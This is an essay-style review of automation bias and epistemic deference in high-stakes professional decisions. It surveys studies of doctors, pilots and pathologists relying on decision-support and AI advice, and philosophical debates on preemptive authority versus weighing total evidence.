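# Epistemic deference to automated systems: operator autonomy and the duty to judge in high-stakes decisions

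## Operators, decision aids and automation bias

Epistemic deference to an automated system means treating its output as more authoritative than one's own judgment because the system produced it. The issue arises wherever professionals work with software that advises them, as when a radiologist sees a program's label beside a scan, a pilot works through an electronic checklist, or a judge has a risk score in the file. The advice is usually good, but professionals sometimes follow it when it is wrong, even with evidence of the error in plain view. Psychologists and engineers have studied this behaviour for decades, first in aircraft cockpits, mostly to learn how often it happens and how to prevent it. Philosophers have paid it less attention. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that it is objectionable not only because it causes accidents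 but also because it interferes with the professional's autonomy and with a duty to exercise human judgment.

### Advising and deciding

A decision-support system is software that alerts, classifies, scores or recommends, but formally leaves the final decision to a person, the operator. Electronic prescribing is a common example. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, built a simulated prescribing system that works much like those in hospitals. The prescriber enters a drug. If the software detects a likely error, such as a dangerous interaction with another drug, it displays an alert, and the prescriber either removes the drug or overrides the alert and gives a reason. If it detects no error, it displays no alert. The absence of an alert is also a cue, because a prescriber who expects warnings will take it as a sign that the prescription is safe.

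Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a range of automation, from systems that only present the relevant data to full automation, where the operator has no part in the decision. The formal division of labour is a poor guide to where on that range a system stops advising and starts deciding. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe an increasingly common arrangement in government in which an official makes the final decision, but an automated system first sorts the cases and so determines what type or quality of human judgment each one receives.

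An operator "in the loop" must approve an action before it happens, while an operator "on the loop" watches a process that runs without them and may stop or override it. *Principles into Practice*, a guide that discusses human control of military AI, gives the example of a pilot in the loop who uses an AI system to identify a target and then explicitly authorises each stage of the engagement. Cummings reports that the crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries during the Iraq war, who were on the loop, had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. The practical difference is that the attack stops if the pilot does nothing but goes ahead if the Patriot crew does nothing.

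The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't settle how much thinking the operator does. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) observes that it generally conveys some degree of direct human involvement. White House policy uses the phrase to bar agencies from employing AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Yet a person can approve every item on a list without reading any of them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sets a more demanding standard. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and is able to intervene. A signature or a veto button shows that the operator could intervene, but not that the operator evaluated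 the decision. The dispute about deference is largely about that evaluation.

The dispute also concerns only some decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues confine their moral argument to high-stakes contexts, where errors may have significant consequences for people's safety, health or even life. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (automated decision-making; 2026) draws a related distinction for data processing. Oversight has to be more formal and robust where processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, while lighter arrangements may be enough elsewhere. On that wording, a bail hearing or a decision about welfare benefits plausibly counts as high-stakes too, although nobody's life is in danger. The stakes depend on the decision the software is used for. Using a program to classify lung scans is high-stakes when a patient is waiting for the result,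 but low-stakes when students run it on old images for practice.

### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on a system's cues when accessible evidence contradicts them. Definitions differ in whether they include a cause. In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka defined it as using the system's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Kazim and Tomlinson describe this definition as still widely used. It attributes the bias to a mental shortcut, in which the operator relies on the cue instead of checking. *Automation bias*, a 2011 systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt with a focus on healthcare, describes the bias more simply as a tendency to over-rely on automation, which leaves the cause open.

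An operator may check a cue, see that it looks wrong and follow it anyway. She has sought information vigilantly enough, so the 1996 wording covers her only if she failed in processing that information, which may or may not be true. The broader definition covers her either way. It has to if the topic is to include deference, because Jovchevski and colleagues locate deference in this "strong" form of the bias and treat the failure to check as a separate, "weak" form.

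Researchers sort the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and errors of omission. An operator commits an error of commission by acting on a wrong cue, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist identifies it as the one on fire, although the cockpit instruments indicate otherwise. An error of omission is a failure to act because no cue came. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because the system gives no alert, although the altimeter and the flight plan plainly disagree. Skitka's definition of commission errors in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments, covers both someone who follows an automated directive instead of verifying it and someone who follows it despite contrary indications from other sources.

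The names can mislead because they refer to the cue, not to what the operator physically does. In the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, a prescriber who withholds a safe drug because of a false alarm makes an error of *commission*, and one who orders a harmful drug that the software failed to flag makes an error of *omission*. Kazim and Tomlinson, drawing on earlier work, associate omission errors with systems that alert and commission errors with systems that recommend. The prescribing study complicates that pairing, because a system that only alerts can lead to commission errors when it raises a false alarm and omission errors when it misses a real problem.

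Most research shows that decision support improves professionals' overall performance, according to Goddard and colleagues, but they say people often overlook the new errors it introduces. Automation bias also does not appear in every setting. Kazim and Tomlinson discuss three Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions in which participants were no more inclined to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. They suspect that familiarity plays a part, since pilots and doctors have long worked with reliable automation and most of the Dutch participants had not. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that generative models could strengthen the bias because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the output warrants, though none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

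The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people discount or override a system's advice, often after seeing the system make a mistake, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), by the French data protection authority CNIL, lists blind acceptance and rejection on principle as two rigid attitudes that can cause human intervention to worsen an automated system's results.

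### Why the evidence must be accessible

An operator who follows a wrong cue does not necessarily show automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues compare two pilots who obey the same faulty navigation instruction. One has flight instruments in view that visibly disagree with it, and the other has no contrary indication. Only the first pilot shows automation bias. The second relied on the best information available and was unlucky, and if anything deserves criticism, it is the navigation system.

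Contradicting evidence is part of the definition of automation bias, since "over-reliance" makes sense only if the operator had something else to rely on. It also lets an observer detect the bias, by looking at whether the operator checked the other source and what happened next. Experimenters therefore take care to supply it. Skitka told participants in a simulated flight task that their automated monitoring aid could miss events or give faulty information, and that all their other instruments were 100% accurate. Lyell and colleagues put a drug reference within reach of every alert and instructed participants to follow the reference if the two disagreed. Participants in these experiments could not reasonably doubt which source to follow, but professionals seldom have that certainty. A doctor and a software tool can both misread a scan, and it can be unclear which reading counts as evidence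 against the other.

Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if the operator could have recognised it as contradicting the cue "with optimal cognitive effort given role-appropriate expertise". Its presence somewhere in the system is not enough. The reference to expertise seems right, because a radiologist can recognise an irregular outline on a scan as evidence when a layperson could not. "Optimal" effort seems a stricter standard than they need, as hardly anyone works at their optimum through a whole shift. They soften it by excluding information that the operator could reach only with unreasonable difficulty, whether because of bad design or workload. Together, these conditions roughly mean that evidence is accessible if a competent person in the role could recognise it, with reasonable effort, as contradicting the cue.

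This condition excludes some cases that people readily call automation bias, possibly including one of the best known. Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues present this as among the most tragic consequences of automation bias, and note that the operators complied with the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. But Cummings adds that the displays were confusing, that the crews lacked training in a highly complex system, and that they had only those ten seconds. It is doubtful that evidence about the approaching aircraft was accessible to them in the required sense. They had reason to distrust the equipment, which is different from having reason to think a particular aircraft was friendly. By the paper's own test, the case looks borderline at most.

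### The lung nodule

Jovchevski and colleagues build much of their argument on an invented case that avoids these complications. An experienced radiologist works with a decision-support system that labels lung nodules, small rounded spots on a scan, as benign or suspicious. The system labels one nodule benign, and acting on that label means discharging the patient without follow-up. The radiologist sees on the scan that the nodule has irregular, spiculated edges, with fine spikes running into the surrounding tissue. The patient also has a long history of smoking. Each of these signs ordinarily warrants further investigation. The radiologist knows that both are well-established warning signs, and she judges from them that the nodule is probably not benign. She still discharges the patient, because she believes that the system is a better authority than she is.

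She is in the loop, since the discharge requires her decision. The stakes are high, because a cancer would have time to grow if the patient went home without follow-up. The evidence is fully accessible to her, since she has already found it and drawn the conclusion. If the nodule is malignant, she has made an error of commission, because she acted on the label the system issued. If the software had instead failed to flag the nodule, the same discharge would have been an error of omission.

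The description omits how often the system is right about nodules of this kind, how often the radiologist is, whether the software took the smoking history into account or worked from the image alone, and whether the nodule was in fact malignant. If the system had a far better record than experienced radiologists on spiculated nodules in smokers, her trust in it might be no greater than it deserved, in which case the word "bias" would not fit. Calling the case automation bias assumes that she trusted the system too much, and that assumption needs its own defence.

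Three questions remain even if one grants it. The first is whether she did something wrong, and whether the answer would change if the nodule turned out to be harmless. The second is whether she acted autonomously, since nobody forced her and she had a reason for what she did, yet she acted against her own assessment of the patient. The third is how she compares with a colleague who reads the word "benign", signs the discharge and never looks at the scan. Both patients go home with the same untreated spot on the lung, and it is not obvious whether the radiologist who looked and then deferred has done something better than her colleague, something worse, or only something different.

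## Failing to check and yielding after checking

The colleague who signs the discharge without looking at the scan shows what Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias, which means following a cue without consulting accessible evidence against it. The radiologist shows the strong form, which means following a cue after attending to such evidence, because of excessive trust in the system. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish the two forms partly because they think the forms deserve different moral criticism. But the distinction also depends on the psychological claim that people yield to a machine even after seeing that it is probably wrong. To tell the two doctors apart, an observer has to know what each looked at and what she thought before signing, and few of the best-known experiments on automation bias recorded both.

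### Saved effort and overtrust

Mosier and Skitka's definition gives the older explanation of automation bias, that people save mental effort by relying on an automated cue instead of checking. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Skitka's group argued in 2000 that the bias comes from limits on how people process information, not from belief in the authority of automated systems. In that study, the belief that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to errors of commission.

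In earlier work by the same group, by contrast, the belief strongly predicted whether people complied with computer recommendations that contradicted the available information. The group suggested that the results differed because all the relevant information was easy to get in the earlier work, and that attention and effort matter more than beliefs when it is harder to get. If so, beliefs may still be important in cases like the lung nodule, where the radiologist already has the evidence and would save little effort by not checking it.

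The other explanation is overtrust. In a 2010 paper that Jovchevski and colleagues draw on, Parasuraman and Manzey describe automation bias as a response "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". Operators may trust a system because of its reputation or because it has served them well. Such trust can be only loosely related to performance. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. Participants trusted the automated aid more after the researchers explained why it might make mistakes, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

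The two explanations overlap. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the same paper by Parasuraman and Manzey as an account of attention, in which people skip verification especially under heavy mental load. Both readings can be right, since an operator who trusts a system has a reason to attend to other things. Overtrust can therefore produce the weak form of the bias as well as the strong one. Saved effort easily explains the weak form, but it does not easily explain why someone would yield after checking and reaching the opposite conclusion.

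Neglect can still explain some errors by people who look at the evidence. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues as saying that automated cues seem to discourage people from seeking other information or from processing what they have "in cognitively complex ways". A doctor might open the scan, register the spiky outline and never think about what it implies. Jovchevski and colleagues could count her as strongly biased, because they treat attending to evidence as anything from merely registering it to forming one's own assessment. That seems too broad, since it is odd to say that she deferred to a system she hardly disagreed with. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite Parasuraman's observation that there is little evidence on whether people who commit such errors give the cue too much weight or simply neglect what they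 have seen. Supporting the claim about deference requires evidence of people who reached their own view and then gave it up.

### What the early experiments recorded

The example of pilots who shut down the wrong engine comes from a 1992 simulator experiment by Mosier and colleagues. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its faulty advice despite the cockpit indicators, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same error. This difference is strong evidence that the automated checklist misled people, but it does not indicate which form of the bias was responsible, because a pilot who never looked at the indicators and a pilot who read them but trusted the checklist would have shut down the same engine.

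The e-prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues is more informative because it also measured how much the participants, 120 final-year medical students, checked. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with prescribing without the software. Reduced checking was one reason for the commission errors. This is good evidence of the weak form, since a student who hasn't opened the drug reference can't have weighed it against the alert. Some students may have read the reference and followed the alert anyway, but the overall figures don't count them separately.

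Radiologists who read a mammogram have the main evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard diagnostic scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Overtrust is a natural explanation, given the early run of correct suggestions, but these figures don't show whether a reader formed an opinion and dropped it, or saw the suggestion first and found in the image what it had led her to expect.

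For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a later experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, a figure laboratories need to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for certain tests. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing. Of 560 assisted estimates, 67 moved across the threshold to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 corrected a wrong estimate and 38 replaced a correct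 estimate with a wrong one. The researchers classed those 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, as automation bias.

Jovchevski and colleagues say that the experts deferred "despite having formed correct independent judgments". But the experts had formed those judgments two weeks earlier, a gap the researchers chose to limit what participants carried over from the first round. An expert who had answered 22% may not have remembered her answer when she saw the image again with the AI's figure beside it. That figure could have influenced her without her overruling any judgment she held at the time. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI, so nobody knows how many estimates would have crossed the threshold anyway. Some probably would have, because this quantity is hard to judge by eye.

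A further difficulty is that the experts gave percentages, not yes-or-no answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same data by modelling each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's 0.44. Suppose an expert's own figure is 22% and the AI's is 34%. If she splits the difference, her final estimate is 28%, which crosses the threshold. The study then counts her as having adopted the AI's verdict, although she has taken its advice without treating it as more authoritative than herself.

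A trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues published in 2024 gives the strong form better support. A player saw another player's record of cooperating or refusing, and judged how likely that person was to cooperate. The player then received advice and decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the other person very likely to refuse, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Here people formed an assessment and then acted against it, and the AI label seems to have been the reason. The game is weaker evidence about whether professionals do this when a patient's health depends on the decision. It also doesn't establish that the players trusted the advice too much, which depends on how good the advice was.

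### Doctors and language models

Newer trials test advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

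Training evidently didn't make these doctors immune. But the trial compared two groups' scores rather than each doctor's opinion before and after the advice, so it can't show which doctors accepted the first plausible diagnosis and which abandoned a better one of their own. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, has the same limitation. In that trial, cues about the reliability of the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

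A doctor can also reach the same wrong diagnosis as an automated system without following it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain conducted 260 deliberately difficult voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The hidden suggestions still provide a useful baseline, because misleading symptoms can lead doctors and software to the same wrong diagnosis independently.

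The most direct recent evidence on yielding comes from dermatology. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer and the medical texts it cited. They had to rate whether each text supported the model's answer before they could keep or change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones.

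In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the model was wrong. The physician abandoned the right answer in 17 of these, or 35%. So doctors do give up correct judgments within minutes of forming them. Physicians also abandoned six other correct answers, and the counts imply that the model had agreed with those. People evidently change their minds for reasons other than advice, but the study can't show how often because it had no group that reconsidered without the model.

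The ratings of the cited texts help to separate deference from persuasion. Physicians gave up their right answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one text supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support. A physician who thinks a passage backs the other answer changes her mind because of what she takes to be evidence. She may have misread it, or the display of citations may have made a wrong answer look well founded, which is how Chanda and colleagues interpret the result. The radiologist did something slightly different. She thought the scan pointed one way but followed the system because it was the system. The two switches without any apparent support look more like hers. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. On this evidence, pure deference to wrong advice exists among doctors but may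 be fairly uncommon.

### Yielding when unsure of oneself

Jovchevski and colleagues answer an anonymous reviewer's objection that the pathologists in Rosbach's study may have yielded because they weren't sure of their own estimates. If an operator has little confidence in her judgment and good experience with a system, following the system seems rational and therefore not a bias. The strong form would then cover only people who follow a cue they are confident is wrong, and a sceptic may doubt that such people exist.

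They accept that the study did not explicitly control for confidence, but the experts rated their confidence after every estimate, and Rosbach and colleagues analyse those ratings in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Reliance was measured from 0 (ignoring the AI's figure) to 1 (adopting it completely) and averaged 0.51. Each additional step of confidence in the unaided estimate, on a five-point scale, went with a drop in reliance of about 0.03, a result of borderline statistical significance. Reliance would therefore be only about 0.12 lower at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Unsure experts relied on the AI slightly more, as the objection predicts, but confidence seems to explain rather little. The analysis covers nearly all the assisted estimates, not just the 38 harmful changes, so it doesn't settle why those happened.

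Asking operators why they yielded may not settle whether they failed to check or yielded after checking. *Automation complacency* (Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues, 2025), a review of overreliance in healthcare, describes a 2023 study that linked nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI to its misleading influence. The clinicians interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply mainly on conceptual grounds that a person overtrusts a system when she relies on it more than its capabilities warrant. Low confidence in herself may cause her to rely on it more, but in their view it doesn't affect whether that reliance is warranted. They add an invented case to show that an unsure person can still be biased. A loan officer assesses a small-business applicant whose income varies in an unusual but legitimate way. He judges the applicant likely to be creditworthy,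 but rates his confidence at only two out of four. An AI scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with gig-economy incomes, but he follows it anyway because it has generally been accurate in his experience.

The conceptual reply goes too far. Whether to follow a system against one's own judgment depends on which is more likely to be right. If a system is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of case, following it makes sense for someone who is right 60% of the time but not for someone who is right 80% of the time. An operator's confidence is relevant because it is some evidence of whether she is more accurate than the system, though it may be poor evidence. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians tended to be more confident with AI support than without it, but that their confidence did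 not track whether its advice was correct. Confidence from *before* the advice may be more informative. In the dermatology study, physicians who saw no support in the cited texts still switched to the model's answer in 17 of the 50 cases where it was right and they were wrong, compared with 2 of 25 where it was wrong and they were right. This may be because they were less sure of their wrong answers.

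Doctors can also yield too little. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials of language-model advice and notes that physicians working with a model did not automatically do better than the model alone. If the model diagnoses some types of cases better than a doctor does, an unsure doctor who follows it more often in those cases will be right more often.

The loan case can meet this criticism with a small addition. The officer goes wrong by trusting the system's general record over a specific reason he has to discount its verdict on this applicant, rather than by lacking confidence. The gap in the data is reason to think only that the system is probably less accurate for gig workers than for others. It might still be more accurate than he is. If he also has reason to think it isn't, his low confidence doesn't excuse him, and strong automation bias is at least a coherent notion. Since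 the case is invented, it isn't evidence of how often real loan officers behave this way.

### Judging the act by its outcome

Jovchevski and colleagues say the loan officer's decision was biased if it *proves to be incorrect*. This condition seems unnecessary, because everything that makes his trust look excessive is present before anyone learns whether the applicant would have repaid. If the business later fails for an unrelated reason, his decision turns out to be correct by luck, but he made it in the same way.

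In Rosbach's study, an expert's estimate moved to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 cases. The study classes 38 of them as automation bias because the AI turned out to be wrong, and the other 29 as beneficial. The experts could not see the correct answers, so the definition does not require them to have acted differently in the two groups. Jovchevski and colleagues adopt this classification and say that whether trust is well calibrated can be determined by checking whether the resulting decisions were correct.

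A doctor can show automation bias by Rosbach's measure even when yielding to the system is sensible. Suppose that a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and a doctor 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases they will disagree 260 times, and the system will be right in 180 of these and the doctor in 80. A doctor who always yields gets 900 cases right instead of 800, so yielding is sensible if she has no further information about individual cases. Yet by Rosbach's measure she shows automation bias in the 80 cases where she was right and the system wrong, or 8% of the total. That is slightly more than the pathologists' 7% and within the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical research, so a rate of this size is compatible with no overtrust.

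The rate also depends on how often the system errs. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists in a randomised trial harmfully adopted a wrong AI label in 12 of 5,264 observations. That is 0.2%, far below the earlier 7%, but the AI was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the pathologists adopted about one in ten of its errors.

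Comparing gains with losses is more informative. The doctor in the calculation gains 180 correct answers and loses 80. The pathologists gained 29 and lost 38, which suggests that moving to the AI's side of the threshold did not help them overall, even though the AI's help brought their percentages closer to the truth on average. However, chance could easily produce a split as close to even as 38 to 29. The ratio also describes the group as a whole, so it can't show which of the 67 decisions involved too much trust.

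Identifying strong bias in an individual decision requires a standard that applies before the result is known. The natural standard is how reliable the system is on cases of this kind, compared with the operator. Researchers can measure this using many past cases with known answers, without knowing the answer to the current case. Dzindolet's participants knew that the aid had made twice as many errors as they had, which is roughly the information this standard requires. Any participant who followed the aid against their own firm judgment, with no special reason to think it was right that time, would have trusted it too much, even if it was correct.

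One weakness of the standard is that "cases of this kind" can be defined broadly or narrowly. The radiologist's system may have an excellent record on lung nodules in general, a mediocre one on spiculated nodules, and no measured record on spiculated nodules in heavy smokers. Whether she overtrusts it can depend on which category is used. Narrower categories fit her patient better but contain fewer past cases. The narrowest contains only her patient, so measuring the system's reliability there means judging by the outcome again. The loan case avoids this problem because the officer already knows which category matters. An operator who has such knowledge and disregards it trusts the system too much, whatever the outcome. By that standard, some of the pathologists' 29 changes that turned out well may have been biased, and some of the 38 that turned out badly may not have been.

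## What epistemic deference is

For Jovchevski and colleagues, deferring means ranking another agent's judgment above one's own "simply because it comes from that agent". Whether the loan officer deferred to the scoring system therefore doesn't depend on how reliable it was for applicants like his, though whether he trusted it too much does. They do not claim that deference is wrong in itself.

On this definition, a person who defers has her own judgment but ranks the source's above it. She follows the source because of what it is, not because of anything it has shown her about the case. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book of that name, describes a closely related feature called content-independence, which means that if the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite too. The radiologist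 in the lung nodule case deferred in this way, since nothing about the label "benign" persuaded her, and she would presumably have followed the label "suspicious" on a nodule that looked harmless to her.

The spiky edges and the smoking history are first-order reasons, meaning facts about the case itself. The system's record is a second-order reason, meaning a fact about how reliable a source is. When the radiologist defers, she accepts the system's conclusion because of its record, even though her first-order reasons support the opposite one.

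### Instruments, trust, advice and orders

A pilot who reads 9,000 feet on an altimeter believes the aircraft is at 9,000 feet, and would have believed 8,000 if the altimeter had shown that, so his belief is content-independent. According to the review, Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS systems as authorities in a basic sense. But the pilot does not seem to be deferring, because he normally has no opinion about the altitude for the reading to override, and he uses the reading to judge for himself how to fly. The label "benign", by contrast, is an answer to the question the radiologist has to judge.

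The boundary therefore depends on how someone uses an output, not on what kind of machine produced it. A program serves as an instrument when it measures a nodule at nine millimetres, but it can take the place of the radiologist's judgment when it labels the nodule benign. The boundary also blurs when a pilot in cloud feels certain he is descending but the altimeter shows level flight. If he trusts the altimeter over his own impression, as he is trained to do, he is deferring to it or coming very close.

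Trust is broader than deference. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, argues that trusting someone involves seeing a reason not to take certain precautions, such as installing cameras to watch a babysitter. A radiologist may trust a patient's account of how much he smoked without treating him as an authority on lungs. Keren distinguishes trusting a person from treating them as an authority by the strength of this reason. It is acceptable to stop weighing the evidence oneself when a trustworthy person has given their word, but if that person is also an authority, relying on one's own weighing is irresponsible.

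Keren also distinguishes deference from taking advice. Trevor makes a claim and says "Trust me", while Esther gives us very good evidence for the same claim. Trevor can't complain that we ignored other evidence if we simply believe him, but Esther can if we believe the claim on her evidence alone. Taking advice means adding it to the evidence we already have, as we should do with Esther's. A pathologist who averages her own estimate and the AI's is therefore taking advice. If Keren is right, a hospital gives its doctors conflicting instructions when it tells them to treat a system as an authority and also to weigh all the evidence for themselves.

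People can also come to agree with a source for their own reasons. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann describes a beginner in a logic course who finds an argument clearly invalid. His instructor tells him that it is valid but has no time to explain why. If he takes her word for it, he defers. If she had shown him a proof and he had followed it, the proof would have been his reason for believing that the argument is valid, no matter who wrote it. The physicians in the dermatology study who changed their answers because a cited text seemed to support the model were also agreeing, at least partly, for their own reasons.

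Obeying an order also differs from epistemic deference. Suppose a benefits clerk believes a risk score is wrong about a claimant, but his office requires him to apply it. He obeys without giving up his own view, so he doesn't defer epistemically. Keren points out that a command can create a reason where there was none before, as a law can create a duty to drive on the left. An expert's statement cannot do this. If she has no good reason for what she says, her statement gives her listeners only a misleading reason to believe it. The clerk may therefore have a good reason to apply a worthless score, because his job requires it, whereas the radiologist's reason for following the label is only as good as the system that produced it.

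### Preemption and the track-record argument

Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed it for authority over action. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator agree to act on the ruling instead of the considerations they were arguing about, and someone who complies only when he agrees with the ruling has not accepted arbitration. Raz holds that such authority is normally justified if people comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following it than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

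Zagzebski applies this account to belief. In her view, an authority's belief is a reason for me to believe the same thing, and it replaces my other reasons on the matter. What justifies this is my conscientious judgment that I am more likely to reach the truth and avoid error by believing what the authority believes than by working it out myself. She supports the view with an argument that Raz made about selling shares. An investor knows only one thing about a financial expert, which is that she makes the right decision more often than he does. The argument, put in his terms, runs as follows:

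1. The expert is right more often than I am on questions of this kind.
2. If I always follow her, I will be right as often as she is.
3. If I sometimes let my judgment override hers, I will be right less often than she is.
4. I should use the method that makes me right most often.
5. So I should let her judgment replace mine.

The earlier example of a doctor and a more accurate system shows why this is appealing. By always following the system, the doctor gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. If she tosses a coin to decide the 260 cases where they disagree, she gets 850 right. So if giving her own judgment some weight amounts to overriding the system at random, she gets 50 fewer cases right.

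The argument's weakest assumption is that overriding lowers accuracy. Suppose that in 50 of the 260 disagreements the doctor notices something the system could not use, and that she is right in 40 of those 50. If she overrides the system only in those 50 cases, she gets 930 right, which is more than either achieves alone. Raz's investor can't do this because he knows only that the expert is more often right. Professionals usually know more, though they can also be mistaken about which cases are the exceptions.

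Keren rejects the argument for a different reason, although he accepts preemption itself. Someone who wants true beliefs and no false ones can suspend judgment. If the doctor does so in all 260 disagreements, she has 20 false beliefs instead of 100, but no answer in those 260 cases. The investor has no such option, since not deciding whether to sell has the same result as not selling. Keren adds that the argument works only under certain assumptions about the harm mistakes do, for example that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The radiologist can leave the question open by ordering a follow-up scan, and her two possible mistakes are not equally bad, since missing a cancer is far worse than rescanning a harmless spot.

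A source can also be more reliable than someone else and still be too unreliable to believe. Keren imagines Al, who is very likely to be wrong about some question, and Sue, a second-year student who is only slightly less likely to be wrong. Following Sue is Al's best method, but that doesn't justify him in believing what she says. It may still justify him in *acting* on what she says if he has to act at once. The track-record argument is therefore more convincing about what people should do than about what they should believe, if they must choose between two options and have no special information about the case.

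### The total-evidence view and the preemptionist answer

On the total-evidence view, a person should treat an authority's verdict as one strong reason and weigh it with their own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, names Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy among the view's defenders.

In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, Jäger (2015) objects that preemption gives particularly odd results when a person and an authority already agree. Suppose a doctor has read good evidence that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and a specialist then tells her the same thing. Preemption requires her to stop basing her belief on that evidence and base it on the specialist's opinion alone. That seems to leave her worse off, particularly if the specialist later turns out to be a fraud. Lange reports that Dormandy also criticises preemption for detaching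 people from their own grounds. Jäger calls preemption a "Hobbesian" approach and proposes a "Socratic" one, in which authorities also help people understand the question better by showing them how their own considerations bear on it. Raz's original account avoids the problem of agreement because he thought an order replaces only the reasons *against* doing what it requires.

Lackey objects that if a physician's word replaces all of a patient's other reasons on a matter, the patient has no reason left to reject absurd advice. Zagzebski gives the example of a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life.

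Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, answer by defending a more limited preemption based on defeaters. A defeater is information that takes away the justification for a belief. Suppose that some objects look red to me. A rebutting defeater is evidence that they are white. An undercutting defeater is evidence that they are under a red lamp. They may still be red, but their looking red no longer supports the belief that they are. Constantin and Grundmann argue that an authority's opinion undercuts a layperson's evidence in a similar way. It gives her reason to think that someone has already evaluated the same evidence better than she can. She still has the evidence, but she can no longer rationally use it to judge the question directly.

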